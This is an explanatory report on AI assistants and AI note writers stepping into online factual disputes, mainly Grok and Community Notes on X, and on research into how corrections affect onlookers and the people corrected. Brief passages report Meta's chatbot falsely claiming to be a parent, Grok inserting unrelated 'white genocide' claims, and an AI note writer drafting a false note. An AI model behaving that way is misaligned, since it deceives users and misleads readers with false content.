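# Should AI systems step into heated online factual disputes, and how

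## What stepping into an online dispute involves

People arguing on social media now often ask an AI system to rule on a point of fact, and some platforms let AI systems draft the short corrections that appear beneath disputed posts. These systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary prose. Their operators have to decide when a system should correct a false claim, where the correction should appear, and who should review it beforehand.

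In a typical small dispute, a homeowner writes on X that heat pumps stop working below freezing, and that anyone who tells you otherwise is selling one. A heating engineer replies that this is nonsense from someone who has plainly never owned one. Others join in, and about forty replies later a user tags Grok, the AI assistant on X, and asks whether the claim is true. Grok answers within moments that heat pumps give less heat in the cold, but models made for cold climates can still heat houses well below freezing. This settles the engineering question but may do little to resolve the quarrel, because the people reading the answer came to the thread for different reasons.

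### Three audiences

A thread is a public post and the replies beneath it, and anyone who speaks in one has three audiences. The first is the poster, who made the disputed claim. People who reply in support of the poster belong to this audience too, because a correction (a message that explains why a specific claim is false or misleading) also affects them. The second is the opponents, who argue against the poster in the replies. The third is the onlookers, who read without taking part and can far outnumber everyone else in a thread that spreads widely.

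Suppose Grok's answer opens with the word "False" and a link to test data. An onlooker learns what he needs within seconds. But the homeowner loses the argument in front of people who have spent the past hour insulting him, and the easiest ways for him to save face are to insist he was right or to attack the assistant. His opponents can screenshot the answer and repost it to mock him, which makes the correction part of the hostility.

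Now suppose a softer answer begins by granting that cold weather does cut a heat pump's output, and doesn't address the error until its third sentence. That makes it easier for the homeowner to back down. But an onlooker who reads only the first line may think the claim is true, and the engineer may feel that the AI is excusing a man who insulted an entire trade. If the operator hasn't decided which audience matters most, the answer will serve one of them by accident.

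People tag the assistant for different reasons, which complicates things further. An onlooker may want to know the answer, an opponent may already know it and want a machine to announce it in public, and a poster may want backing. They all type much the same words, and some type them as a joke. Landymore writes in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* that "@Grok is this true?" became "a meme and mantra" well beyond X.

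### Facts, values and motives

The homeowner's post does more than make a claim about heat pumps, and a dispute like this one can be about facts, values or motives. Evidence could in principle settle a dispute about facts, such as the outdoor temperature at which a heat pump stops delivering heat. A dispute about values concerns what matters or what people ought to do, such as whether a government should push households to give up gas boilers. Evidence is relevant to that question, but two people can agree on every measurement and still answer it differently. A dispute about motives concerns why somebody is saying something. The homeowner thinks the engineer is after a sale, and the engineer may suspect the homeowner of repeating a gas company's talking points. Motives are facts of a kind, but the thread seldom contains the evidence for them, so an LLM reading it has little chance of finding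 out who pays whom.

Heated threads mix these disputes partly because one sentence can raise several of them. "Anyone who tells you otherwise is selling one" protects the claim about temperature by discrediting in advance the people best placed to test it. Attacking motives is also easy, because it takes no data and lets the attacker ignore everyone else's. And people tend to answer the part of a post where they feel most confident, so the engineer writes about temperatures, the homeowner writes about government overreach, and each concludes that the other is dodging.

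In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, describes how an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating California's ballot counts. Elon Musk, the owner of X, and others amplified the images as evidence that someone was rigging the Los Angeles mayoral count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The numbers had changed, and why they changed is a factual question that evidence can answer. But much of the heat came from the accusation that officials were crooks, which is about their motives. An AI system can explain how a count gets updated, but if it also vouches for the officials' characters, it joins a dispute about trust in which it has no special standing.

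### Forms of intervention

A requested reply is a public answer that an AI assistant posts because a user tagged it in the thread, as in the heat pump case. It appears immediately under the assistant's name, without human review.

An uninvited reply is a public AI answer that nobody in the thread asked for. The operator whose software picks the thread makes the choice to reply. DW's *Fact check* (2025) recounts an early example from April 2024, when Meta's chatbot reportedly told a Facebook group for New York parents that it was itself the parent of a gifted child with a disability, and offered advice on special schooling. The distinction between invited and uninvited replies can blur, because an invitation covers only the question asked. In May 2025, a user asked Grok about the television company HBO and received remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok's developer,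 xAI, blamed on an "unauthorized modification".

A note sits beneath the post itself, outside the replies. On X it is a Community Note, a short sourced text that appears once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. An AI note writer is an automated account that drafts such notes for people to rate. X's developer documentation limits these notes to 280 characters and requires a source link; Meta's *Community Notes* sets a limit of 500 characters and also requires a link. The format leaves little room for quarrelling, and X screens for it too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the system, describes the entry test for AI note writers. The test includes a software model that scores whether a note addresses the claims in a post without imparting opinion.

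A mediator, human or AI, helps the parties understand each other without deciding who is right. In the heat pump thread, a mediator might suggest to the engineer that the homeowner is afraid of a cold house and a large bill, and to the homeowner that the engineer objected to a temperature, not to that fear. Mediation suits disputes about values and motives, which may have no right answer. But it leaves any false claim uncorrected, and onlookers can still see it.

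The last form is private help, in which a user drafting a reply asks an assistant to check a claim or tone down a sentence, then posts the result under their own name. Grok has a separate tab for such questions. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Comes to X Chat* reported that in December 2025 X also added an option to its messaging service that sends a chosen message to Grok for analysis. Others in the thread can't see these exchanges, but Musk confirmed that messages a user sends to the AI are unencrypted.

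| Form | Who asks | Who sees the message | Who checks it before it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested reply | A user in the thread, often a party to the argument | Anyone who opens the replies | Nobody |
| Uninvited reply | Nobody; the operator's software picks the thread | Anyone who opens the replies | The operator, if anyone |
| Note beneath the post | A user who requests one, or a writer who picks the post | Anyone who sees the post | Volunteer raters who usually disagree |
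| Mediation | One or both parties, or a moderator | The parties, and onlookers if it happens in public | The parties, who accept or reject each restatement |
| Private help | The user drafting a reply | That user alone, until they post | The user |

When someone tags an AI assistant in a thread, it posts its first draft publicly, so any checking happens afterwards and in public. Raters review a note before it is published, which takes time and may end with no note at all. Some operators of AI note writers add their own check. DiResta, who runs one for election rumours, personally approves each draft before the raters see it.

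On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta notifies posters when a note is added to their post. They cannot remove the note, but they can request another review by different contributors. The note stays visible during that review.

The column on who sees the message also doesn't always hold in practice. In October 2025, an AI note writer on X proposed a note wrongly stating that a current MSNBC clip of a Boston protest dated from 2017. Only some X users could see the draft, and raters never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Platforms are also deliberately widening the audience for notes. Meta attaches a published note to reshares of the post and alerts some people who had reposted or commented on it. In July, Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you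 liked or reposted* that X was working on similar alerts.

One form of intervention can also trigger another. When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note and passes the post to the AI note writers. Tagging Grok once can therefore produce an instant, unchecked reply and, hours later, a note that a crowd of raters has checked.

### From fact-checkers to AI note writers

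R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* lists three main ways of correcting misinformation at scale: professional fact-checking, enforcement by platforms, and crowdsourced checking. Large platforms relied for years on professional fact-checkers, who choose a claim, investigate it and publish a finding that the platform can turn into a label. In January 2021, Twitter began piloting a crowdsourced system called Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes. It used bridging, which means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree instead of by total approval. After buying Twitter in 2022, Musk laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and relied on the notes. YouTube added a notes feature in 2024 (Poynter, 2025). Meta adopted notes in 2025 and ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. TikTok announced its own version, Footnotes,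 in April 2025. *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok* (Presser, 2025) describes Footnotes as an addition to the company's work with more than 20 fact-checking organisations.

Grok entered the same arguments separately. xAI launched it in November 2023, and users without a subscription gained access in December 2024, but at first they had to leave the argument to consult it. On 7 March 2025 Musk announced that they could call on it in a reply, in a post that KOCPC (2025) reproduced: "Just reply to a post with @grok!" The feature was rough on its first day, when heise online tested it and got no answer to a follow-up question (*Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*). Users took it up anyway. Between March and September they asked Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, to check posts on X almost 1.4 million times, according to an estimate reported in Indicator's *Grok is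 this true*.

X then announced on 1 July 2025 that it would allow AI note writers. It promised that their notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", as quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). The first AI writer began operating on 2 September. That autumn, by CJR's count, eight such accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that the public saw each day. By June 2026 a single system, the Community Writer, which belongs to X's own Community Notes team, accounted for 52 percent, as Miller and colleagues report. Outsiders can still build AI writers, as DiResta did, but X itself now drafts many of the notes that its users rate.

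### What is running now

Tagging Grok in a thread on X has been a paid feature since 12 March 2026, although everyone can still use the private Grok tab, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). Only subscribers can therefore request a reply in a thread, but anyone can read it. People and AI note writers both propose Community Notes, and human raters decide which ones appear. X has also been piloting collaborative notes since February. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes the process: a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and other contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

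Meta publishes notes only in the United States and still uses professional fact-checkers elsewhere. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026), which argues for keeping professional fact-checkers, cites fact-checking labels on around 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over roughly six months. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel of experts, advised that any global rollout of notes should be conditional, according to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026). In September, Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. It plans to publish notes there and phase out the fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works.

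TikTok's Footnotes opened in the United States in the summer of 2025 with nearly 80,000 eligible contributors, according to Dexerto's *TikTok launches Footnotes in the US to add context to videos*.

### The order of the decisions

It makes sense for someone who runs an assistant or a platform bot to start with what corrections achieve, both for onlookers and for the person corrected, because that determines whether intervening is worth the effort. The operator then has to separate the factual claim from the values and accusations around it, and check it. If the claim fails the check, the operator decides whether to intervene, and can still stay out. An operator who does intervene then chooses between a reply, a note and mediation. The wording depends on that choice, since a 280-character text beneath a post has to be written differently from messages in an open-ended exchange with an angry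 homeowner. People then answer back, sometimes with a new claim and sometimes with proof that the assistant was wrong. Finally, the operator has to test whether the intervention did any good.

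## What corrections do to readers' beliefs

On average, people believe a false claim less after reading a correction. The change is usually small, and much of it can fade within weeks. For years, critics of public correction argued that a correction could instead leave readers believing the false claim more strongly than before, which researchers call the backfire effect. If this were common, an operator would have good reason to keep an AI assistant out of every heated thread.

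### The backfire effect

Most of the worry goes back to experiments on American undergraduates that Nyhan and Reifler (2010) described in *When Corrections Fail*. In the autumn of 2005, they gave 130 students a mock news article about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. One of the two versions also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that Iraq had held such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them right before American forces arrived.

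Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the article with the correction agreed, compared with 32 percent of those who read it without. Among the other students, agreement was 13 percent with the correction and 22 percent without it. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that people argue silently against unwelcome information, and that those who argue hard enough can end up with more reasons for a belief than they started with.

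Their follow-up experiments in the spring of 2006 gave mixed results. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also backfired among conservatives. Of those who read the correction, 67 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 36 percent of those who hadn't read it. But when the researchers ran the Iraq experiment again with a simpler question, the correction worked on conservatives. They also corrected a claim they expected liberals to believe, that Bush had banned stem cell research. This correction persuaded centrists and conservatives but had little effect on liberals.

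The groups in which corrections backfired were also very small. The Iraq result comes from 33 conservatives split between two versions of an article, so it would have disappeared if a few of them had answered differently.

Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same thing on a far larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarised issues, where backfire should be most likely. None of the corrections backfired. Nyhan himself has since argued, in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, that preventing backfire is not the main problem. In his view, false beliefs last for years after fact-checkers debunk them because politicians and the media keep linking them to group identities.

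### Noise that looks like backfire

Some researchers saw backfire when others, with bigger samples, could not. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, traced much of it to unreliable questions, which the same person may answer differently on two occasions even if nothing has changed their mind. Somebody who has never thought about whether Marmite contains meat may rate their belief that it does at 3 out of 10 today and 6 out of 10 next month. If a researcher corrects the claim in between, that random change looks like backfire.

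Two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, tested whether corrections had an effect beyond the normal drift in people's answers. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and some then read a correction of each claim. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again. The ratings from the group that had read no corrections were used to measure the drift.

In the first experiment, an average of 24 percent of uncorrected people raised their rating of a given claim by two points or more, compared with under 13 percent of corrected people. The second experiment showed a similar gap. No claim in either experiment had significantly more of these increases with a correction than without one. Among corrected claims, the increases were more common when the rating question was less reliable (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73).

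In *Searching for the backfire effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed earlier studies and found that 81 percent of reported backfire effects came from single-question measures, which tend to be less reliable than measures that combine several questions. Nyhan and Reifler had used a single question for each claim.

### Familiarity, threat and partial failure

People often use the phrase "backfire effect" for problems that have different causes or aren't backfire at all. One of these problems concerns familiarity. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they meet it again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency, known as the illusory truth effect, across 182 studies. A correction normally has to repeat the false claim, so a reply explaining that heat pumps do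 not stop working below freezing could, in principle, leave a careless reader remembering only "heat pumps" and "stop working".

There is little evidence that repeating a myth in order to correct it strengthens belief in it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker and colleagues, 2020) reports that the only clear demonstration was in an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine leaflet that set myths beside facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports a failed attempt to reproduce a similar result.

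The risk of backfire ought to be greatest for onlookers who first hear of a false claim from its correction. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested this with 1,156 people and invented news reports. In one report, a football club's chairman explained that a player's exclusion from a match was not due to a failed drug test. Some readers had seen no earlier mention of a drug test. They did not rely on the drug-test story more than people who had never read about it, either immediately or a week later. But when the researchers chose scenarios to make readers sceptical of the correction, they found mixed evidence of backfire. This matters for an AI assistant because some people in a hostile thread will distrust whatever it posts.

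Identity threat is a proposed cause of backfire, but it can occur without backfire. A reader may feel that a correction insults people like him, resent it, and still believe the claim less. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors found no sign that corrections backfired more often when people rated the claim as important to themselves or to society. But they did not measure how closely people identified with each claim or whether the correction made them feel threatened. Their participants also read the corrections in a quiet survey, while the homeowner in the heat pump thread reads his after an hour of insults. How he then behaves is a separate question from what onlookers believe.

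When a correction falls short, it has usually still worked in part. People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after they have read and understood a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. This is a reason to expect less from a correction but not to withhold it, since those readers may still believe the claim less than they would have without the correction.

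### The average effect

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published one of the best-known meta-analyses of corrections, pooling the results of many studies. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Their corrected estimate of the effect was d = 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

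Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number mixes two different things. The meta-analysis counted the fall in belief after a correction as a positive effect, counted the false belief that remained as a negative one, and averaged them. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) illustrates the problem with a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would make the diet look useless.

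Chan and Albarracín defend their method in their 2025 *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They say that by "debunking" they meant removing a misconception, not just weakening it, so a score of zero means that a correction removed as much of the false belief as it left behind. They add that only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, so they could use more of the data by analysing the effects together.

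The fall in belief is the more useful number for deciding whether a bot should reply, because the false post is already in front of the onlookers and the choice is between correcting it and saying nothing. Chan and Albarracín estimate this effect at d = 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. The estimate may be too high because experiments in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published record, which they take as a possible sign that researchers leave such results unpublished. Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model, and advises against quoting either figure because the studies differ so much.

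The newest related meta-analysis found a smaller effect for conspiracy beliefs, which are harder to change. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* (2026) combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16, in a unit nearly identical to d. The interventions included fact-checks and other methods. Results varied widely, and some interventions seemed to strengthen the beliefs, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026). With an average this small, chance alone would produce some negative results.

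### From effect size to readers

To see roughly what these averages mean in a thread, suppose 1,000 onlookers have read that heat pumps stop working below freezing. Their strength of belief follows a bell curve, and anyone above a fixed threshold counts as a believer. If the threshold is at the middle of the curve, 500 of them believe the claim.

A correction with an effect of 0.39 moves the whole curve down by 0.39 standard deviations. The line stays where it was, so it is now 0.39 standard deviations above the average. About 34.8 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, which leaves 348 believers in every thousand readers, a net drop of 152. Across the confidence interval, the drop ranges from about 110 to 190.

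The size of the drop depends on how many readers believed the claim at first. If only 200 of the 1,000 did, the same effect leaves 109 believers, a drop of 91. With the smaller effect of 0.16, the drop is 64 if 500 readers believed the claim at first and 42 if 200 did.

Many of the people who cross the line were already close to it and have changed their minds only slightly. These figures also assume that every onlooker reads the correction, as participants in experiments generally do. If only one in ten onlookers scrolls far enough through a thread to see it, 152 becomes about 15.

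### Learning from someone else's correction

Bode and Vraga study health misinformation on social media, including what onlookers learn from seeing someone else corrected, which researchers call observed correction. Onlookers have posted nothing, so they have no public position to defend. In one of Bode and Vraga's experiments, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects, which suggests that a correction's content can matter more than its source.

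A confident reply that wrongly disputes a true post can also mislead onlookers. *The Power of the Crowd* reports that comments under a post could mislead readers as well as help them. Its experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom included more than 170,000 observations on topics such as climate change and 5G.

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested replies like those ordinary users write. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw a short comment beneath four of the false posts saying that the claim was wrong. For others, the comment also included a link to a news organisation's fact-check, with its headline visible. Everyone rated each claim's accuracy on a four-point scale.

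| Country | Fall in perceived accuracy, comment alone | Fall in perceived accuracy, comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| United Kingdom | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A fall of 0.08 would result if 80 readers in every thousand moved down one step, say from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate", and the rest didn't move. Only the Indian result with a link was clearly distinguishable from zero. The effects on willingness to share the posts were about as small, and across the three countries the link made no significant difference.

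The British figures are low partly because British participants hardly believed the false posts before seeing a correction, so their belief couldn't fall much further. An operator can expect a similarly small effect whenever a bot corrects a claim that most onlookers already reject. The comments were also very short, and participants couldn't open the links. An LLM can quickly write a fuller explanation and could even tailor it to the reader.

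### Corrections from an LLM

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants took part simultaneously in groups of 10 to 28. In each of three rounds, they rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. The control group then saw three answers from other participants, while the treatment group saw two plus a message from a bot. Participants in both groups could then change their own answers.

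The bot used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now more than two years old. Software predicted which news sources and style of argument each person preferred. The bot then drew on a collection of over 70,000 news articles to write a message in that style.

People's stated beliefs moved closer to the best evidence in both groups, by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. The difference of 0.25 points is equivalent to 250 in every thousand people moving one extra point closer. This is a larger effect than any of the short comments had, although the two experiments used different scales and topics.

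Participants could also choose whose answers to see in later rounds. About 70 percent of those with a bot followed it at least once. Participants with a bot also tended to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the people they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group, even though the researchers excluded each participant's most accurate choice. An LLM's message may therefore affect whom people listen to next, as well as what they believe about one claim.

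The experiment is better evidence that a bot can persuade people than that it can check facts, because the researchers told the bot which statements were true. No group received an accurate but impersonal message, so the experiment cannot show how much the personalisation contributed. Participants also had no history with one another and no audience to impress. In a public thread, an assistant cannot tailor a single reply to each person.

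### How long the effect lasts

Proma and colleagues measured beliefs within minutes of the bot's message, but the gains shrink over longer periods. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people through two experiments. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded within two weeks. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), which tested a real fact-check during the 2017 British general election, also found short-term effects.

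Corrections lasted longer in the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, where belief in the false claims was still clearly lower three weeks later. Participants had read explanations of about 60 words, each citing a reputable source, and had then said how surprised they were by each one. Somebody scrolling past a reply gives it far less attention, which may explain part of the difference.

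Chae, Groeling and Song found that simple reminders of a correction significantly extended its effect. A note that stays attached to a post each time someone reshares it might remind people who see the post again, while a reply deep in an old thread is unlikely to be read twice. An effect that fades in two weeks lasts long enough for a claim that matters only briefly, such as a rumour about where to vote tomorrow, but a claim about heating systems will still be circulating next winter.

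### Doubt about true claims

Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Fact-check? True!* (2026), fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made true ones seem less credible. This adds to people's existing tendency to doubt the news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32).

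Short corrective replies of the kind that appear in threads seem to do almost no harm to readers' belief in true posts. Altay and colleagues tested whether correcting some posts changed how people rated the true posts beside them. The ratings rose by 0.001 points when the corrections had no link and by 0.04 points when they had one, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Lessons on how common misinformation is may have produced different results because they give readers more reason for general suspicion than a reply that disputes one claim about heat pumps.

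If a bot posts corrections everywhere, even a tiny drop in belief in true posts could matter, because it would apply to every true post a reader sees. Suppose a feed contains nine true posts for each false one. If a correction lowers belief in the false post by 0.09 points and belief in each true post by 0.01, the total drop for the true posts is also 0.09, which cancels the benefit.

Corrections can also make people too trusting of claims that haven't been corrected. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning label, people rated the unlabelled ones as more accurate, presumably because they assumed that somebody had checked them. An AI assistant can counter both problems by confirming true claims as readily as it corrects false ones. *Fact-check? True!* cites recent experiments in which confirming accurate content strengthened people's belief in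 it. Assistants have many chances to do this because users tag them to ask whether posts are true.

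## What corrections do to the person corrected

Unlike the onlookers, the homeowner in the heat pump thread has a public position to defend. His reaction also matters beyond that thread because he will keep posting.

In studies of public correction on Twitter (now X), the people corrected mostly carried on as before, and some shared slightly worse material afterwards. But people who discussed a false belief privately with an LLM became noticeably less sure of it. This may be because people dislike backing down in front of an audience, though the two sets of studies also differ in several other ways.

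### A stranger's reply on Twitter

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) posted links to fact-checks in reply to tweets by 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. Each user had shared one of 11 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. One article claimed that Donald Trump, as a landlord, had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog.

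The replies came from bots that looked like ordinary people, each with at least three months of history and 1,000 followers. The replies were polite, even hesitant. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* gives an example that begins "I'm uncertain about this article — it might not be true" and then mentions a Snopes link.

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. About three quarters of the users leaned conservative, and none had more than 10,000 followers. The researchers randomly chose the day each user would get a reply, so they could compare people who had just received one with similar people who were still waiting.

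In the 24 hours after a correction, users retweeted news from sources that were about 1 percent less accurate. The partisan slant of their retweets rose by just over 1 percent, and the toxicity of the language by about 3 percent. Their original tweets did not get worse. Rand, one of the researchers, takes this as a sign that the correction affected their attention, since retweeting takes less thought than writing a tweet and a distracted person is more likely to do it carelessly. He suggests that a public correction may shift people's attention from accuracy to something like embarrassment. The effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to share the user's politics, so dislike of the other party doesn't explain them.

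These are small changes over a single day, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone stopped believing the false story. The replies may also have come late. 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, a reader's summary of the paper, gives the delay as about 81 days. A stranger replying to a post from nearly three months ago may unsettle people in a way that a prompt answer from Grok, under its own name, would not.

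Most people corrected on Twitter don't respond. Martel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users ignored 73 percent of corrections. They tried to get more responses by having some bots follow a user and like three of their tweets the day before correcting them. When the bot's party matched the user's, this raised the proportion who engaged with the correction by 6.6 percentage points, but much of the increase came from people who rejected it. When the parties differed, 18 percent of the corrections didn't reach the user, probably because many users had blocked the bot after it followed them.

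### Four weeks after a Community Note

A Community Note corrects the poster just as publicly, but nobody has to reply to him. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,854 accounts on X and 57,935 "correction events" between October 2022 and June 2024. In about half of these events, a note appeared beneath a post. In the other half, someone proposed a note for a similar post, but it didn't get enough support to appear. The researchers counted the original posts that each account published in the four weeks before and after the event, nearly 12 million in all.

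They used a method called difference-in-differences, which attributes to the note only the part of an author's change that a similar author without a note doesn't share. Suppose the homeowner publishes 40 posts in the four weeks before a note appears on his heat pump claim and 36 in the four weeks after. If a similar author whose note never appeared also went from 40 posts to 36, the note probably had nothing to do with the drop. This works if the two authors' posting would have changed by the same amount had neither note appeared.

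After a first note, posting changed by an estimated −0.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 2.6 percent). The researchers also used GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, to judge how misleading the posts were. They found no clear change in the number of misleading posts in the four days after a note, with an estimated change of 3.8 percent (confidence interval, −0.7 to 8.4 percent).

The average combines different responses. After a note, the quarter of accounts that had published the highest number of misleading posts beforehand posted 10.2 percent more, while the rest did not change detectably. In a second analysis with a different statistical method, the increase was about two and a half posts a week. These accounts also appeared to publish 8.3 percent more misleading posts, but that result is only suggestive because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers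 adjusted for the number of comparisons. The proportion of their posts that were misleading didn't clearly change, so they seem to have posted more of the same kind of content.

One narrower result still held after the adjustment. Misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic rose by 11.9 percent in this group. These users may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, or they may simply write this kind of misleading post most often.

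In the study by Chuai and colleagues, raters determined who received a note, rather than random assignment, so the posts with notes may have been more plainly wrong than the comparison posts. Something else that changed at the same time could also explain the extra posts. For example, a news event might have drawn raters to an account and given its owner more to say. The researchers can't tell whether people read the notes on their posts, let alone believed them. The sample also excludes accounts that were suspended, deleted or made private before the data collection.

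The researchers also counted only original posts, not reposts or replies. The Twitter experiment found harm in retweets but none in original tweets, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Notes still reduce reposting of the misleading post and lead more authors to delete it, but they don't seem to make those authors more careful next time.

### Arguing with an LLM in private

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on private correction. The researchers had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Participants explained the theory and their reasons in their own words, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers told the model to persuade them out of it "based on their own reasoning". It answered their particular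 points, and they could argue back.

Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale. The effect remained two months later, whereas the effects of the fact-checks that Chae, Groeling and Song tested had largely worn off within two weeks. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026), Costello said that the effect was four to five times larger than his team had expected and that they rechecked all the data.

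The same three researchers then tried to find out which part of the conversation caused the effect. In *Just the facts* (2025), they tested eight versions of the exchange with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. But it disappeared when the model had to persuade people without factual counterevidence, according to a summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026).

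In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested beliefs with much deeper roots in prejudice and identity. In January 2025 they assigned 1,224 Americans who held such beliefs to one of three groups. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also now an old Anthropic model, and another talked with it about working from home. The third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

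The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale compared with the chat about working from home. The bare warning lowered it by only about four points. About half of the immediate change remained a month later. The conversations worked less well on the people who initially believed the most antisemitic theories.

Researchers disagree on whether it helps to know that the other party is a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. The label made no detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by 5.

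In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. They suggest that people have grown warier of LLMs, particularly on questions about their own health. An operator can't get the larger effect without deceiving people, but even the openly labelled chatbot reduced confidence.

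Correcting one false belief doesn't make someone better at spotting the next. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, sometimes with a chatbot's help and sometimes alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percent while they had help. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. The group is small, and spotting a fabricated picture is a different skill from judging a claim about heat pumps. But the result doesn't support the hope that a poster who loses an argument to an AI will check his next claim himself.

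Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise this whole line of research in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, published in *Media and Communication*. They argue that most of the experiments measure short-term changes in attitude and treat the chatbot as if it were the same for everyone, although each conversation develops differently and people have very different ideas of what they are talking to. They read what unpersuaded participants had written in the transcripts of the 2024 experiment. Some thought the model naive for trusting official sources, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

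They worry that some of these people left believing the theory more strongly, which an average would hide. The angry messages don't show this, since a person can be furious with a chatbot without becoming surer of his theory, and the larger studies of backfire suggest that it is uncommon for corrections to strengthen a belief. The criticism is stronger when applied to later corrections, because somebody who decides that liberals program all chatbots may dismiss the next correction before reading it. A rating of one belief at the end of the conversation would miss this.

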